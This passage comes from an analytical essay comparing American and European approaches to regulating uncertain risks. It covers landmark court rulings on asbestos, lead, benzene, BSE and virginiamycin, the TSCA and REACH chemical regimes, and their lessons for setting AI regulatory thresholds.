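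The standard objection to cultural explanations, which Jasanoff reports, is that political culture is just a name for whatever other explanations leave unexplained. They also risk being circular. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) applies the idea of regulatory style to AI and finds that the EU tries to anticipate risks, while the United States legislates once specific risks are clearly present. This description is useful, but a style inferred from AI laws cannot also explain them. To explain those laws by culture, a researcher would first have to measure it somewhere else, for example in how the same country's courts treated chemicals. Even the description depends on whether one looks at the statute or at how it is applied, since Harcourt and colleagues judge the American approach to be stricter in practice because it is easier to enforce.

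### Two meanings of uncertainty avoidance

Surveys are a more direct way to measure culture. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and a later project called GLOBE both score countries on "uncertainty avoidance". The term covers two attitudes that can conflict, though it sounds like the right variable.

People who dislike an unknown technology will want someone to check it before it spreads, so they will probably favour licensing, or at least triggers that take effect early. Others dislike vague duties and want to know in advance exactly what the law requires. They will probably oppose a trigger that depends on an official's opinion of how much a model helps a novice, and might prefer to wait until someone can write a precise rule. The same high score could therefore predict either early action on thin evidence or a refusal to act on it.

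GLOBE associates a high uncertainty avoidance score with traits that could both help and hinder the adoption of trigger-based rules. According to Tallinn University's *Uncertainty Avoidance*, high-scoring societies rely on formal policies and procedures and strongly resist change. They could resist frontier models or the laws that restrict them, since both are changes.

A compute threshold or a licence with a fixed list of tests would satisfy both attitudes, because each applies early and leaves little to interpretation. The two attitudes conflict only over rules that apply early but are vague, such as a capability threshold that a regulator applies case by case. Anyone who uses uncertainty avoidance to explain a country's AI rules should say beforehand which attitude they mean. Choosing afterwards is particularly tempting because, as a University of Queensland researcher points out, Hofstede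 and GLOBE rank countries in opposite orders on this measure.

### The reversal around 1990

In his later book, Vogel gave a different account. He summarises it in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), an essay for The Regulatory Review. Between 1960 and 1990, American rules on health, safety and the environment were more likely than European ones to be strict and precautionary. The United States was tougher on car emissions, new drugs and substances that deplete the ozone layer, for example. After about 1990 the positions reversed, and Europe adopted the stricter rules on matters such as hormones in beef, cosmetics and climate change. (Statistical comparisons have since questioned how general this reversal was.)

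Vogel gives three connected causes. First, public alarm about new risks became more frequent and intense in Europe than in America. Second, policy-makers' preferences diverged. American environmental laws had grown substantially under the Republican presidents Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush, but Republicans in Congress turned against such laws in the mid-1990s, while European conservatives often continued to support strict standards. Third, American courts and agencies came to demand more rigorous risk assessments, partly because policy analysts had argued that many earlier rules were needlessly strict. Europeans, after a series of failures that they blamed on lax rules, adopted the precautionary principle.

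If lasting cultural habits decided how much evidence a government needs, the two sides should not have changed places within a few years. A narrower cultural explanation might still hold. The United States made rules through open argument and litigation both before and after 1990, so culture might determine how a country regulates but not how strictly.

The third cause looks more like learning than a change in administrative culture, because the habits involved changed in response to recent mistakes. It can also be read as a cultural change, since it concerns how courts and agencies handle evidence. Americans had come to worry about regulating harmless things and Europeans about failing to regulate dangerous ones, each group reacting to the errors it believed it had just made.

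### Developers, scares, laboratories, parties and imitation

The simplest alternative explanation is that governments protect their own industries. France depends heavily on nuclear power, and Jasanoff notes that scholars have used this to explain its muted reaction to the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and Britain, which produced acid rain, were less willing to control sulphur than Canada and Norway, which received it. By the same logic, a country with large AI developers should be slower to restrict them, because it bears more of the cost C.

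Jasanoff objects that governments often choose rules that burden their own industries. They do, but such rules can still benefit some firms in those industries. Kagan notes that some businesses can always comply more cheaply than their competitors. A developer that already runs expensive safety tests may welcome a law that makes its rivals run them too. Testing the explanation therefore requires identifying, before the government chooses a rule, which firms would gain from it.

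A disaster raises people's estimate of p and also discredits the experts who said there was nothing to worry about. Vogel attributes the rise of the precautionary principle in Europe partly to a belief that scientific experts often cannot identify risks adequately. Britain's agriculture ministry, for example, which was responsible for both helping and regulating the beef industry, is widely thought to have underestimated how easily mad cow disease could spread.

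Events explain when a country acts better than they explain what it does. Large oil spills drew attention to water pollution in Britain and the United States in the 1960s, but the two countries responded in the very different styles that Vogel described in 1986. Chernobyl alarmed much of Europe but apparently not France.

A state's technical capacity limits which rules it can enforce. A government that cannot test a model has to rely on FLOP counts, another country's test results or the company's own claims. Enforced capability thresholds are therefore likely to appear only after a state has its own evaluators. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) observes that the United States and China both have large research and commercial AI sectors but organise regulatory authority differently, so technical strength does not seem to determine the form of regulation. The comparison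 is not decisive, however, because expertise in private companies is not necessarily available to the regulator. Capacity may also depend partly on culture, since a respected civil service can recruit experts more easily.

Some of the most specific evidence is for party control. Kagan describes a 1986 study by Scholz and Feng of how fifty state-level agencies in the United States enforced workplace safety law. Agencies issued fewer serious citations and smaller fines after Ronald Reagan replaced Jimmy Carter as president, and in states with Republican governors or Republican-dominated legislatures. These political factors mattered much more than accident rates. The strongest predictor was the strength of organised labour, but Scholz and Feng measured this by the rate of safety complaints, and dangerous workplaces presumably produce more complaints, unionised or not.

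Elections change enforcement faster than they change statutes. Reagan's appointees tried to soften regulation, but Congress refused to weaken the main laws on clean air and workplace safety, and advocacy groups often won when they challenged the appointees in court. Party control should therefore explain sudden shifts in executive policy better than it explains the content of statutes.

Governments also copy each other. Vogel found that California and other American states modelled many of their rules on European ones, and that global companies often applied European standards to everything they sold. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts two versions of this for AI. In one, the EU sets the global standard. In the other, its AI Act is one approach among several, and governments learn from each other's attempts. The first should produce close copies of the EU's rules,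 and the second more variety.

The vocabulary of AI governance has so far spread more widely than the triggers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, finds that almost all twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, drawn from the same few international documents. Yet only the EU and South Korea use a quantitative trigger. Jurisdictions may use similar language because they share experts, but apply it differently because of their culture, capacity or interests.

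Imitation also makes the other explanations harder to test, because laws that copy each other are not independent evidence. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the AI safety law that Illinois passed in July 2026 as the third in a set that state legislators appear to have coordinated. Counting those laws as three separate decisions would overstate the evidence about any one state's culture.

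### Telling the explanations apart

If administrative culture determines the choice, a jurisdiction should treat incomplete evidence in much the same way for decades, under governments of either party, and for hazards as different as pesticides and AI models. The same habits should appear not only in speeches and statutes but also in the decisions of courts and agencies, which elections affect less immediately.

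Stability alone is weak evidence that administrative culture shapes a country's rules, because a constitution or an industry's interests can also stay the same for decades. Cases in which only one factor changes are more informative. If a government reverses its rules within a year or two of an election, with mostly the same civil servants, judges and companies in place, culture did not determine that choice. If a country keeps its approach after losing the industry it was supposedly protecting, interests are the weaker explanation.

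| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative culture | Similar choices over decades and across hazards, visible in courts and agencies | The rule reverses while courts and agencies keep their habits |
| Political structure | Style changes when the division of power changes | Old habits survive a major change in who holds power |
| Domestic developers' interests | Rules follow what influential local firms want, and differ by industry | A government imposes costly duties that all its leading firms oppose |
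| Alarming events | Rules tighten soon after a scare, mainly for that hazard | Strict rules arrive without a scare, or a scare changes nothing |
| State technical capacity | Enforced capability thresholds follow the creation of a testing body | A state with strong evaluators still waits for harm |
| Party control | Policy changes soon after power changes hands | The rule survives a change of party |
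| Diffusion | Similar wording in dissimilar jurisdictions that share experts or firms | Rules stay different despite the same advisers and companies |

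## How much proof courts demand before a regulator may act

Courts are a good place to look for lasting habits in handling evidence, because judges usually outlast governments and must write down their reasons. When a company challenges a safety rule, judges must decide how strong the evidence of harm had to be and who had to supply it. Their answers have varied between countries, and within one country in rulings only a few years apart.

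### Fibres in the water and lead in the air

From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and eventually discharged about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior. The federal government and three states sued to stop it, arguing that the waste contained asbestos-like fibres. In the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), five federal appeals judges reviewed the evidence from a 139-day trial. Asbestos workers who breathed in asbestos fibres had died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate. But nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was dangerous, how many were in the drinking water, or what level was safe. Researchers had examined tissue from dead residents of Duluth who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and found almost no fibres that could have come from the plant.

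The judges concluded that harm was not more likely than not. They ordered the company to stop anyway, because the law covered pollution "endangering" health and they took that word to include potential harm. The burden of proof was on the governments that had sued, and a "reasonable medical concern" was enough to meet it. (The company had also broken state pollution rules, so the order didn't depend on the health evidence alone.)

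That concern did not justify the immediate closure that the trial judge had ordered. The court gave the company, which employed more than 3,000 people, time to move its dumping onto land at an expected cost of $243 million. This matched the remedy to the strength of the evidence, which makes sense if a low probability of harm can justify a gradual change but not a shutdown. According to Huch (2024), later studies failed to establish a serious threat from the fibres. The order may still have been right given what the judges knew in 1975, but regulators who act on this standard will restrict a fair number of harmless things.

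The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was slow to act on leaded petrol. After an environmental group sued, a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether lead in petrol needed controls for health reasons. In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in steps over five years. It knew that lead is poisonous at high doses, that people absorb it from the air, and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. It could not show how much harm the lead from cars did, because people also take in lead from food, paint and dust, and because everyone breathed in some lead, leaving no unexposed group for comparison.

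The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers argued that this wording required the agency to prove actual or at least probable harm. A D.C. Circuit panel threw out the agency's rule, but the full court reinstated it by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can justify action, just as a large chance of lesser harm can. In terms of the decision rule, the agency could consider p × L, not just p.

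The agency could also rely on incomplete data, trends and theoretical projections, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". It had to explain its decision but not prove it right, and the companies then had to persuade the court that the decision lacked a rational basis.

The manufacturers had pointed to another section of the same Act, which let the agency begin setting national air quality standards only for pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health. The D.C. Circuit read that phrase as requiring actual harm, and thought the stricter test was reasonable because national standards disrupted so much of the economy. The same Congress had therefore put both a demonstrated-harm rule and a precautionary rule in one statute, a difference that is hard to attribute to a national attitude to uncertainty.

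### The benzene limit

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was very little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. A study at Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, but all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. OSHA relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, under which it assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise and set the limit as low as industry could manage. The equipment needed to meet the new limit would cost about $266 million, and about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

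In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a workplace can be safe without being risk-free, and that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene. Stevens left the agency to decide where to draw the line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million.

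Stevens also wrote that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk. The harm itself did not have to be likely. OSHA could meet the standard by showing a risk of one in a thousand, as long as that risk was probably real. Stevens allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported, and said it need not wait for deaths. Only three of the nine justices signed this part of the opinion, so it is weaker authority than its fame suggests.

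An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, each worker's risk would be about one in 2,000, half the risk that Stevens thought might well be significant. OSHA might have won if it had accepted the estimate and called the risk significant. Instead, it rejected the estimate and relied on its policy of putting the burden of proof on industry. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had shifted that burden in some other laws but not in this one.

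OSHA issued the 1 part per million limit again in 1987, this time with its own estimate of the risk. The ruling had delayed the limit by nine years.

American courts issued the lead and benzene rulings within four years of each other. The rulings fit Vogel's view that these courts came to demand more rigorous risk assessments, but differences in the wording of the two statutes may explain the contrast just as well. Later rulings did not all favour industry. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust and held that the agency did not have to weigh their costs against their benefits, but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) a lower court threw out most of an EPA ban on asbestos.

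### New powers from old laws

Without a "clear mandate" in the statute, Stevens also refused to assume that Congress had meant to give OSHA so much power over American industry. The court has since developed this idea into the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

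The doctrine concerns an agency's authority, so better evidence of harm does not satisfy it. Earlier in 2022 the court had blocked an OSHA rule that would have required about 84 million workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested regularly. The virus had already killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the agency lost because the majority thought Congress had given it power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general.

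*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also limited agencies by ending a forty-year practice in which judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. In the leaded gasoline case, the majority gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger", although it also thought the interpretation correct. A court today could not rely on that deference. Agencies still have leeway over scientific facts and over questions that Congress clearly left to them. An American agency could therefore regulate AI models on incomplete evidence if Congress authorized it to, but would struggle to find that authority in a law written decades ago for another purpose.

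A legislature can avoid most of this by writing the trigger into the statute. Courts generally uphold economic legislation that has any rational basis, so a developer could not defeat a statutory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP just by showing that nobody had proved that models above it are dangerous, though it might have other constitutional objections, such as free speech. Rulings like the one on benzene show how far officials may go under existing laws, but they are poor evidence of what legislators want. They also strengthen Kagan's prediction about the form of American rules, since a vague mandate is now riskier for an agency than a number in the statute.

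### Uncertain and hypothetical risks in Europe

The leading European ruling came out of the crisis over mad cow disease, or BSE. British cattle had suffered from it since at least 1986, and in 1989 Britain banned the riskiest parts of the animal from human food. In March 1996, according to a European Court of Justice press release, British scientific advisers identified new cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in young people with unusual symptoms. They thought exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation, but nobody had proved it. Within days the European Commission banned all exports of British beef.

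To overturn the ban, Britain had to show that the Commission had made a manifest error, and it failed. The European Court of Justice held in *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998) that, with so much uncertainty, the Commission could act without waiting for the reality and seriousness of the risk to become clear. Later research supported the suspected link between BSE and the human disease, but it did not support the suspected harm in the Lake Superior case.

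The Commission set out its general approach in a 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. It said officials should first identify a potentially dangerous effect and assess it as far as the data allow. Any measure should then be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures in similar cases, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to review as the science improves. The Commission was willing to make producers supply the evidence in particular cases, but not as a general rule. This position is much closer to the Rio Declaration than to Wingspread.

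The courts set the minimum evidence needed for precautionary action in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic used to make farm animals grow faster. In 1998 the EU's member governments withdrew its authorisation. They feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, so that related human medicines would stop working. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the drug's only manufacturer, asked for the ban to be suspended during the case. A judge refused because, according to a European Court of Justice press release, economic interests cannot outweigh public health.

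In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, which included accusations that the authorities had made errors in the risk assessment and misused the precautionary principle, according to the UNEP record of the case. Passages quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the court's rulings, show that the authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They had to assess the probability and seriousness of the harm before acting.

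A risk counts as uncertain if some scientific evidence supports it, but not enough to establish that it is real or how large it is. It is hypothetical if the only argument for it is that nobody has ruled it out. If authorities could act on hypothetical risks, they could ban almost anything, since nobody can prove that a product carries zero risk. The authorities in the Pfizer case had experimental evidence that resistance could spread, so the risk was uncertain rather than hypothetical. They could also disagree with their scientific committee, provided they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

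Italy tested the same limit when it suspended sales of food made from several types of genetically modified maize that were already lawfully on the market. In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a country could suspend sales before a full risk assessment was possible, provided it made the assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed and pointed to specific evidence of a risk rather than suppositions. Italy bore the burden of proof because the food was already on sale.

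OSHA's benzene limit would probably have survived under the European test. Benzene was known to cause cancer, and the only question was whether it did so at low doses. European judges asked whether enough science supported the concern, while Justice Stevens wanted the agency to say roughly how large the risk was and why it mattered. The American test therefore demanded more, but both tests required evidence and neither made regulators wait for deaths.

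European law also allows challenges to measures for being too weak. In 2007 the Court of First Instance annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat after Sweden objected. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the courts have applied a quantitative threshold in such challenges to regulatory acts, and that this approach is legally defensible but misses the true nature of the principle.

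Judges may follow the European Commission's guidance on the precautionary principle more consistently than legislators do. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined fifteen European laws and rulings and found that the laws followed the guidance inconsistently. The rulings followed it more often, by requiring plausible evidence of a hazard. EU legislation is therefore less consistent than the case law alone would suggest.

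### Provisional measures in trade law

The World Trade Organization (WTO) applies a further test to food safety rules, because governments sometimes use them to keep out foreign goods. Its SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, lets countries choose their own level of protection but requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment.

The United States and Canada used this agreement to challenge the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. They had to make an initial case, which the EU then had to answer. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban. The EU had general studies suggesting that the hormones could cause cancer, but none that assessed the residues in meat from cattle treated this way. The judges did not require a minimum size of risk, and they accepted that a government could rely on a respected minority of scientists,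 but they did require evidence about the specific risk that the EU was regulating.

The EU might have relied on Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures when there is too little scientific evidence for a proper risk assessment. A country using it must act on the information available, look for more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU instead defended its hormone ban as a permanent measure. In a later dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel found that other European bans did not qualify because a proper assessment was already possible.

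Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement would be a sensible pattern for AI thresholds set on limited evidence, although the agreement does not cover AI models. The article lets a regulator act first but requires it to find out whether it was right. In the earlier example, running a study while the safeguards were in force greatly strengthened the case for acting early.

### The biology trial in court

Suppose an agency ordered safeguards on the chatbots in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and a developer sued. The agency would cite the estimate of an 85.5% chance that chatbots help with a typical laboratory task, and the companies' own inconclusive tests. The developer would reply that chatbots had not helped more novices finish. None of the rulings above concerned AI, and each depended on a particular law, so the predictions below are rough.

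| Standard | Who would have to show what | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead ruling | The developer, that the agency had no rational basis for seeing a significant danger | The agency wins, because the severity of the harm makes up for weak evidence |
| Benzene opinion | The agency, that a significant risk is more likely than not | Doubtful without an estimate of the risk of an attack |
| Pfizer ruling | The agency, that it made a scientific risk assessment, and then the developer, that the assessment was manifestly wrong | The agency wins if its assessment is competent |
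| Article 5.7, by analogy | The agency, that the evidence is insufficient and that it is seeking more | The safeguards stay while a larger trial runs |

Under the benzene opinion, the agency would need more than the 85.5% figure, because it would still have to connect help with laboratory tasks to a significant risk of an attack. If ten people a year tried to build a weapon, and the chatbot raised each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it would add about one in a thousand to the yearly chance of an attack. These numbers are invented, and the agency would have trouble defending whatever numbers it used instead. Stevens's examples also concerned the chance that one exposed person would die, so they give little guidance on a rare event that could kill many people at once.

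Courts would also have to decide whether a model that is probably safe can still pose a significant risk, a question the benzene case raised less sharply. In the earlier example of an alarm that was probably false, the flagged model had a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. An agency could argue that a 15.5% chance of catastrophe is a significant risk, far above one in a thousand. A developer could reply that the agency must show that this model is more likely than not dangerous, which it could not do. The agency's argument fits better with Stevens's remarks about cautious assumptions and not waiting for deaths. But a court that preferred the developer's argument would block most precautionary rules made under a statute like OSHA's, because much of the uncertainty about AI is over whether a given model is dangerous at all.

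### From permission to duty

These rulings concern when a regulator may act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that governments must regulate AI because it could cause human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on the probability. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they hold is a general principle of international law. They accept that most experts who warn of this danger do not call it likely.

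Their legal premise is contested. In the hormones case, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. The evidence could also be a problem, at least in a court that followed the Pfizer ruling. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A survey of opinions is not a risk assessment. A judge might dismiss extinction as conjecture while accepting biological misuse, which researchers can at least study with experiments, so the largest possible loss might have the weakest legal case. That case would be stronger under the ruling on lead, which lets severity compensate for a low probability, but even those judges wanted more than a guess.

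A duty to regulate would also leave the choice of rule open, since a government could try to meet it with anything from a disclosure law to a licensing requirement.

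## Chemicals: proof of risk in America, data before market in Europe

Since the 1970s, governments have had to decide what to do about tens of thousands of industrial chemicals that were already in use but largely untested. The United States required its regulator to prove that a chemical was risky. The European Union first tried something similar for chemicals already in use, then required companies to supply safety data to keep selling them. Both systems have run long enough for their results to be compared.

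### Ninety days to object

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical. The notice describes the chemical's molecular structure and expected uses, but companies generally did not have to test the chemical before submitting the notice, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only about 15% of notices included any health or safety data, so the EPA mostly predicted toxicity by comparing the molecule with similar ones.

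If the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start production. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explains that the EPA could restrict the chemical if it found that it had too little information for a reasoned evaluation and that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk". This standard of proof was low enough that a willing agency could have acted on very little evidence. But the EPA bore the burden of proof and had to meet it within the 90 days.

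The law regulated older chemicals less strictly. About 62,000 of the roughly 72,000 substances on the EPA's list were already on the market when the agency began reviewing new ones in 1979, and they stayed on the market without review. Over time people mistook this for approval, according to a legal article on Mondaq, and manufacturers built their processes and supply chains around these substances. To restrict one, the EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the substance "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk, and it had to choose the least burdensome remedy.

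### Evidence needed to get evidence

The EPA could require tests on an existing chemical only by issuing a rule, and it usually had to find first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk. Without tests, it had little evidence for that finding. The Act also allowed test rules, without any sign of toxicity, for chemicals that companies made in large quantities and that reached many people, but the agency still had to write each rule and defend it in court. GAO found that these rules took three to five years to finalise, and that companies then needed another two to two and a half years to carry out the tests. By 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. GAO attributed this to the agency, rather than the companies, having to bear the cost and delay of obtaining data.

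Companies also had a reason not to test their chemicals, because they had to tell the EPA about any data suggesting a substantial risk. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem in AI, where engineers may avoid writing down their concerns, but under TSCA the law itself created the incentive.

The EPA got more data through a voluntary programme. Companies agreed to supply test results for most of the roughly 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, but had still not agreed to do so for over 200. GAO pointed out that even with good data, the agency had to show unreasonable risk before it could restrict a chemical. A disclosure programme can supply missing data, but it doesn't change the standard of proof for acting.

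### Ten years on asbestos

In 1979 the EPA began its biggest attempt to use its power over existing chemicals, targeting asbestos. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency ordered a staged ban on most products containing it. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million. That is between $2.2 million and $5.4 million per life.

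In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But they faulted the EPA's procedure, because the agency had announced only after its hearings ended that it had used exposure to similar products to estimate the benefits of banning some products. They also held that the EPA had chosen a ban without working out the costs and benefits of each less burdensome option.

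TSCA required "substantial evidence" for a rule. On paper, this was a lower standard than more-likely-than-not, since a finding could survive even if the evidence also supported the opposite finding. But the court called the test stricter than the one for most agency rules. In effect, the EPA needed substantial evidence both for the danger and for its choice of remedy for each product.

The court's criticism of the remedy had merit. It calculated that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200–300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years, a disparity obscured by the average for the whole rule. A ban on brake linings might have been worth its cost even though a ban on shingles was not. But costing every alternative for every product is itself very expensive, and the EPA had already spent ten years on one of the best-studied poisons in industry.

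The judges left the ban in force only for new uses and for products no longer being made. Rothschild (2024) recounts that the ruling led people to regard TSCA as a dead letter, and that the agency stopped trying to use it to ban chemicals. From 1976 to 2009, the agency used the law to restrict only five existing chemicals, including asbestos. GAO contrasted this with the European Union, which had largely banned asbestos, and urged Congress to reduce the burden of proof.

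### The 2016 reform and its first test

Congress amended TSCA in June 2016, with support from both parties. The EPA can now order tests without first writing a rule or finding a risk, which largely breaks the loop. It must work through existing chemicals on a timetable, decide without considering cost whether each poses an unreasonable risk, and restrict those that do. It no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. Production of a new chemical can no longer start just because the agency has not objected; the agency must first make a decision about the risk.

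The EPA missed all but one of the later deadlines for its first ten existing chemicals, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemicals. It completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals between 2017 and 2022, the National Law Review reported. Fewer than 10% were finished within 90 days, and more than half took 181 days or longer. Managers blamed a shortage of money and expertise. An overworked agency let untested chemicals through under the old rule, whereas under the new one it holds up harmless ones too. Any government that plans to license AI models would face the same choice between letting untested models through and delaying harmless ones if it had too few evaluators.

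In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, 35 years after its first attempt. The same year it banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers whose fumes have killed workers, and put strict controls on the other 13. For most of those 13 uses, it set an eight-hour exposure limit of 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 25.

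On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the methylene chloride rule. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) explains that the judges held that the EPA should have assessed each use separately instead of reaching one conclusion about the whole chemical. They also found no substantial evidence for the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) interprets the ruling as a warning that the agency needs a robust justification to dismiss contrary information in its files.

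The Fifth Circuit therefore made similar demands in 1991 and 2026, although Congress had rewritten much of the statute in between. This could reflect a lasting judicial habit or the substantial-evidence standard, which Congress had kept. The Fifth Circuit is also only one regional court. A month before the 2026 ruling, the D.C. Circuit upheld an EPA decision under a different statute, the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. According to the law firm Stinson, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the agency needed to find only that releases of two "forever chemicals" *may* cause harm.

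Party control also mattered. In May 2025, four months after Donald Trump returned to office, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit it would stop defending two of its positions on methylene chloride, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). By March 2026 the agency was revising three chemical rules from the previous administration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA's Revision* (2026).

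Republicans in Congress also proposed to narrow the 2016 law. The EPA currently has to consider uses of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Bill To amend the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), a discussion draft, such uses would count only if they were "more likely than not", the phrase from the benzene opinion. The change would probably matter most for unusual but dangerous uses. (A similar test for AI would exclude nearly all deliberate misuse, since few users of any model try to build a weapon.)

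Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. The outgoing Congress might still renew the fees that companies pay for chemical reviews, but Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thinks it is unlikely to make more substantive changes to TSCA.

### No data, no market

Europe's old system, like America's, let existing chemicals stay on the market. From 1981 companies had to test new chemicals before selling them, but this rule didn't cover the about 100,000 substances already on sale. A 1993 regulation made public authorities responsible for assessing the riskiest of these. They put 141 on priority lists and made slow progress.

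REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, replaced this arrangement. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must gather data on its properties and register it in a central database (Ranger 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). Without a registration, the company may not sell the substance. The law covers both old and new substances, and companies must provide more data the more of a substance they make or import each year.

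| Tonnes a year | Main data added at this level | Usual deadline for existing substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, skin and eye irritation, mutations in bacteria, harm to water fleas and algae | 2018 |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety assessment | 2018 |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn offspring, long-term harm to aquatic life | 2013 |
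| 1,000 | Effects on unborn offspring in a second species, a full reproductive study, sometimes a cancer study | 2010 |

At the two higher levels, the company first proposes the animal tests to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which decides whether they are necessary.

Registration is much weaker than licensing. ECHA checks that the file is complete, but it does not approve the substance, and a company may keep selling something that its own tests have shown to be hazardous. REACH has two further procedures for controlling hazardous substances. Under authorisation, the EU lists substances of very high concern, such as carcinogens, and after a set date nobody may use them without permission. The applicant has to show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Under restriction, the authorities ban or limit a substance,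 and they must show that the risk is unacceptable.

"No data, no market" therefore makes companies produce the information, but leaves the state with much of the burden of justifying a ban. Europe does differ from America, but less than the slogan implies. For new substances, REACH even relaxed the old European rule, which required notification from 10 kilograms a year.

### What the files contained

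By the 2018 deadline, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances in Europe. The EPA had needed nearly three decades to require tests on fewer than 200. However, much of the European data was poor. ECHA asked for more information in roughly three-quarters of the files it examined closely in 2018, though the share across all files is probably lower because it tends to pick suspicious ones. Early on, its completeness check was largely automatic, and a company could pass by filling a field with a weak argument for skipping the test. The law originally required ECHA to examine only 5% of files for quality, a share the EU later raised to 20%.

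Some companies did not register at all. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes an enforcement project in which inspectors in 29 countries made 2,603 checks. About a third of the substances in imported mixtures had no valid registration, and inspectors found breaches for 16% of the restricted substances they examined. Online sales make the problem worse because inspectors cannot open every parcel from abroad.

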